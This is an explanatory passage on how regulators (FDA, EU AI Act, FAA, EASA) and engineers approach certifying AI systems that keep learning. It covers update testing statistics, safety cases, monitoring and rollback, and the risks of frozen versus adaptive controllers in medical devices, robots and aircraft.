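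The description states this aim and its limits. The protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the program, test the result and release it. Suppose the approved version detects 95% of emergencies and gives ten false alarms a day. The protocol might require any new version to detect at least 95% of emergencies in patients whose data was not used in training, with fewer than ten false alarms a day. A version that detects 93% with two false alarms a day would fail, even though nurses might prefer it. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. For example, retraining mostly on older patients might make the program miss emergencies in younger ones, so the protocol could require a separate test for each age group.

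In the discussion paper's second scenario, the retrained program can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. However well this feature performs, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, because the plan covered only detection.

The guidance does not rule out automatic updates, but the manufacturer has to say whether the software will make each change by itself or a person will review it, and whether the change will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients. Automatic local updates are the closest to continual learning and the hardest to test, because each device becomes a separate version and the hospital may not have enough labelled cases to check it.

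A plan of this kind can cover a hardware fault only if the manufacturer has foreseen it. For instance, it could let a device recalibrate a sensor that drifts within known limits, but it could not cover what a network learns after an unforeseen failure.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also allows for planned changes. After a substantial modification, the provider of a high-risk system normally has to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, however, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

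Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A robot that slipped once on gravel and then avoided it could develop such a loop, because it would never collect the data that could correct its estimate of the risk.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

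The Act applies to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which brings the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting specifications in response to Chapter III, Section 2, according to its consultation page. That section contains the article on feedback loops but not the one on planned changes, so aviation would need its own rule before a manufacturer could get changes to a flight controller approved in advance.

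### Aircraft: learned and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, a manufacturer may use data from service to train a new version of a learned model, but each version needs its own safety assurance. This requirement limits how often the manufacturer can update the model.

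Even a frozen network is hard to approve. Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a design back to a requirement, and nobody can do this for thousands of learned weights. The FAA estimated that internationally agreed methods for learned AI in highly critical functions might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

Learning AI has a further problem because nobody can qualify every version. The FAA concludes that assurance must either cover the learning process or come from the system's operating environment. It suggests that new regulations may be needed, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification. But it gave this work a lower priority and expected it to stay at the earliest research stage for more than three years. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts.

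The distinction is less clear for a policy that adapts from memory, such as LocoFormer. Its weights never change, so it seems to count as learned AI, but its response to a locked knee depends on the previous 18 seconds. Testers would have to test it with different histories as well as in different situations.

In Europe, the second issue of EASA's AI concept paper (March 2024) recommends strict version control, so that only tested and approved models go into use. A network that changed its weights in flight would become a new, untested version at every update. EASA limits where manufacturers can use even fixed models. Aviation assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. EASA said it would at first exclude supervised learning from levels A and B, and accept unsupervised learning only at level D. A network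 that moves an airliner's main control surfaces would normally be at level A.

Formal rules are at an earlier stage. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for AI on 10 November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. A manufacturer can train a policy by trial and error in simulation and then freeze it, so including reinforcement learning does not mean EASA accepts learning in flight.

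Industry groups SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). As of August 2025, the target for publication was June 2026. EUROCAE lists a separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target of June 2027.

| Authority or law | New version retrained by the manufacturer | Learning during use | Status in late 2026 |
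|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | No new application if an approved plan covers it | Possible if the plan covers automatic changes | Final guidance |
| EU AI Act | New assessment after a substantial modification | Planned changes do not need a new assessment | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| FAA | Safety assurance for every version | Research topic | Roadmap |
| EASA | Only tested and approved versions | No established route to approval | Specifications and new guidance in draft |

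### How many tests an update needs

If a system has a probability p of failing in each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n.

To show that a robot fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. At 15 seconds a run, as in the tests of the four-legged A1, this takes 12.5 hours. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total.

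Most of the robot experiments were far smaller. Using APROL, the hexapod with a blocked leg reached its goal in all eight runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. The A1 practised for 300 seconds, or 20 runs, and even 20 runs without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 14%.

For large airliners, the usual target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Aviation therefore relies on analysis, redundancy and control of the design process, and uses tests to support them.

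The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that they represent the conditions of use, and that the system stays the same throughout. Continual learning breaks the last assumption, so strictly speaking, the count of clean runs goes back to zero each time the weights change.

Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If a manufacturer tests 20 such models over the years, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A plan that allows many updates should therefore use a stricter test than a single approval would. It should also use new test data, because developers who keep choosing models by their score on the same data will eventually pick one that does well only on that data.

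### What evidence survives an update

Some evidence does not depend on the model's weights, so it still counts after an update. This includes tests of the motors and sensors, the list of hazards, and the proof for a backup controller. A certified region of weights also remains valid as long as the new weights lie inside it. Test scenarios can be reused, but the updated model must be run through them again.

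Recordings from service are less useful for testing a new flight controller than for testing a new version of the intensive care program. The new program can process old recordings and produce the alarms it would have given. A new flight controller would have moved the aircraft differently after its first command, so the rest of the recording no longer shows the conditions it would have flown in. The controller needs new tests in a simulator or in the air.

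An unchanged backup can greatly reduce the testing that each update needs. Suppose the learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the backup fails once in a million takeovers. If these failures are independent, both happen together about once in a billion hours. The manufacturer can then test each new version of the learned controller for 3,000 hours instead of 3 billion. It must show the backup's reliability only once, but this takes 3 million takeovers without a failure or a convincing proof.

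The FAA lists three research questions about such systems: whether the designers built the evaluation model correctly, why the backup shouldn't be used all the time if it can guarantee safety, and how confident anyone can be that it does. Real-DRL's test on a four-legged robot suggests a reason not to rely on the backup alone. The teacher, which serves as the backup, finished the course more slowly than the learned policy. Confidence in the backup is harder to justify after a hardware fault. A jammed actuator can disrupt the learned controller and also invalidate the model behind the backup. The two failures are then no longer independent, so multiplying their probabilities greatly underestimates the chance that both occur.

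A fault also removes evidence that an update would leave intact, since thousands of hours on a healthy aircraft show little about how the same controller flies with a jammed tail surface. There is rarely time to collect more evidence after the fault. The pilot of American Airlines Flight 191 had about 15 seconds, which is enough time for one run of the A1.

Most of the evidence must therefore come from fault injection, before a real fault occurs. A robot would have to walk continuously for about a year and a half to complete 3,000 runs of 15 seconds for each of the 1,050 combinations of faults and ground in the earlier example. A simulator can complete the runs much faster, but someone must then show that it represents the damaged machine correctly.

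### Arguing that an adaptation is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2022, the software researchers Simon Diemert and Jens Weber proposed four classes of adaptation, based on what each requires of the safety case.

| Class | What the safety case has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | The adaptation cannot affect safety | A rover learns when to send its photographs |
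| Static assurance | Every possible adaptation is safe, shown before use | A robot chooses among gaits that have all passed testing |
| Constrained assurance | Checks during operation allow only safe adaptations | A backup controller limits what the learner can do |
| Dynamic assurance | The system updates the safety case itself during operation | A robot learns to walk after damage nobody foresaw |

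The examples are illustrations and do not come from Diemert and Weber. FDA's change control plans are closest to constrained assurance, because each new version has to pass checks that the manufacturer and FDA agreed on in advance. Learning after an unforeseen fault belongs in the last class, for which none of the regulators has an established method. Engineers can sometimes move a problem to an easier class by restricting what the system may learn, but this also limits which faults it can recover from.

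Self-adaptive software is often designed to monitor a machine, analyse the data, plan a change and then carry it out. RoboSAPIENS, a European research project on robots that adapt to unforeseen situations, adds a step called "legitimate" after planning, to verify that the change is safe before it is made.

The cart with crossed wires shows how this step could work. Monitoring finds that the error has grown from 10 metres to 18. Analysis estimates that the motor's effectiveness b is about −1, and the planner proposes the reversed rule u = +0.8x, which multiplies the error by 1 + 0.8b at each step. If the data show that b is between −1.2 and −0.8, this factor is between 0.04 and 0.36, so the error shrinks in every case and the change passes the check. If the data only show that b is between −1.2 and 0.2, the factor could be as high as 1.16 and the error could grow. The check rejects the change,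 and the cart needs more data or a safe way to stop. While the check runs, the old rule keeps pushing the cart away from its target.

### An architecture for monitoring, retraining and certifying

In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) built and partly tested a more complete system for the US Navy. It was meant to track aircraft on ships' decks and keep learning at sea. Several image classifiers each give an answer, and a manager program weights each answer by its estimate of that classifier's reliability.

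Each classifier has a reserved set of weights and an active set that learns. The active set replaces the reserved one only if three conditions hold:

- A person approves the change, unless the operator has switched this requirement off.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The old weights no longer meet them, or the new ones are better and the operator has allowed changes that merely improve performance.

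The last condition is unusual. It is useful because it keeps a working model unchanged by default, which avoids the risk of an unnecessary update.

A monitor also runs the classifiers on a stored test set to detect forgetting. New images have no labels, so the monitor cannot measure accuracy on them. Instead, it looks for signs of trouble, such as an image that differs greatly from the training data or close scores for the two most likely answers. Depending on the problem, it can alert a person, start retraining or shut the system down.

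The tests used pictures of handwritten digits, gradually rotated to imitate a changing environment. A classifier trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees scored 100% at 10 to 20 degrees but 22% at 90 to 120. Retraining kept the system accurate well beyond its original range in a test with slow changes, but hardly helped in one with fast changes. The paper gives the fast change as 10 degrees per step and the slow one as 5 to 20, so it is unclear how much the speeds differed. Each test ran only three times.

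If speed explains the difference, the design would probably work less well for most hardware faults, which happen faster than a digit slowly turning. Two other parts of the design were meant to predict future conditions and certify that the system would meet its requirements in them. Goodman and colleagues left testing both for later, so their experiments support the monitoring and some of the retraining, but not the certification.

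### Version records and rollback

Rollback means returning to an earlier approved version when a new one goes wrong. In Goodman and colleagues' design, a successful update overwrites the reserved weights, so a system that needs rollback must store the older weights elsewhere. Each stored version needs a record of its training data, its test results and who or what approved it.

For a machine that can break, the record should also state the condition of the hardware. Suppose a robot learns to walk with a weak motor and its new policy then starts to malfunction. If the last approved version dates from before the motor weakened, rolling back would restore a policy that was never approved for the robot in its current condition.

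Investigators also need to know which weights the system was using at the time of an accident. For a frozen model, the version number is enough. If a network with 100,000 weights keeps learning, saving them all every second would produce about 1.4 GB an hour. A recorder could store less by saving the starting weights, all the training data and every random number, so that investigators could repeat the learning. This would reproduce the weights only if the computer made no errors, and a memory fault may be one of the suspected causes of the accident.

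### Frozen models and the risk of refusing to adapt

A frozen model behaves the same way in every aircraft, so experience from the whole fleet counts as evidence about one system. If engineers find a defect in one aircraft, they know the others have it too. When models learn in flight, they gradually diverge, and good test results for one are weaker evidence about the others. Learning can also make a machine harder to control, as it did when the F-15's network caused roll oscillations.

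But a frozen controller is also risky, because a fault can change the conditions it was approved for. Suppose a serious fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft then crashes half the time with a frozen controller and a tenth of the time with an adaptive one. Adaptation then prevents four crashes per million flight hours. If it runs all the time, it is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than four crashes per million hours of healthy flight. Showing this would take about 750,000 healthy flight hours without a crash caused by adaptation.

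Keeping learning off until a monitor detects a fault lowers the risk. If the monitor gives one false alarm in 10,000 hours, and one false alarm in 100 leads to an accident, adaptation causes one accident per million hours and prevents four. The case for adapting therefore depends heavily on how reliable the monitor is.

A system that prevents more accidents than it causes could still fail certification, because certification has traditionally considered only the harm a system does when it fails. EASA's 2026 draft would partly change this, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the assurance level required of the system by one step. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so a controller that learns to fly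 a damaged airliner probably would not qualify.

The draft also allows manufacturers to gather evidence from "shadow operations", in which a system processes real data but does not control anything. This would suit a fault detector. A hundred aircraft flying 300 hours each without a false alarm would show that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000 hours. Shadow operations would provide much less evidence about recovery, because serious faults are rare and the aircraft does not carry out the shadow controller's commands, so there is no record of how a damaged aircraft would have responded to them.
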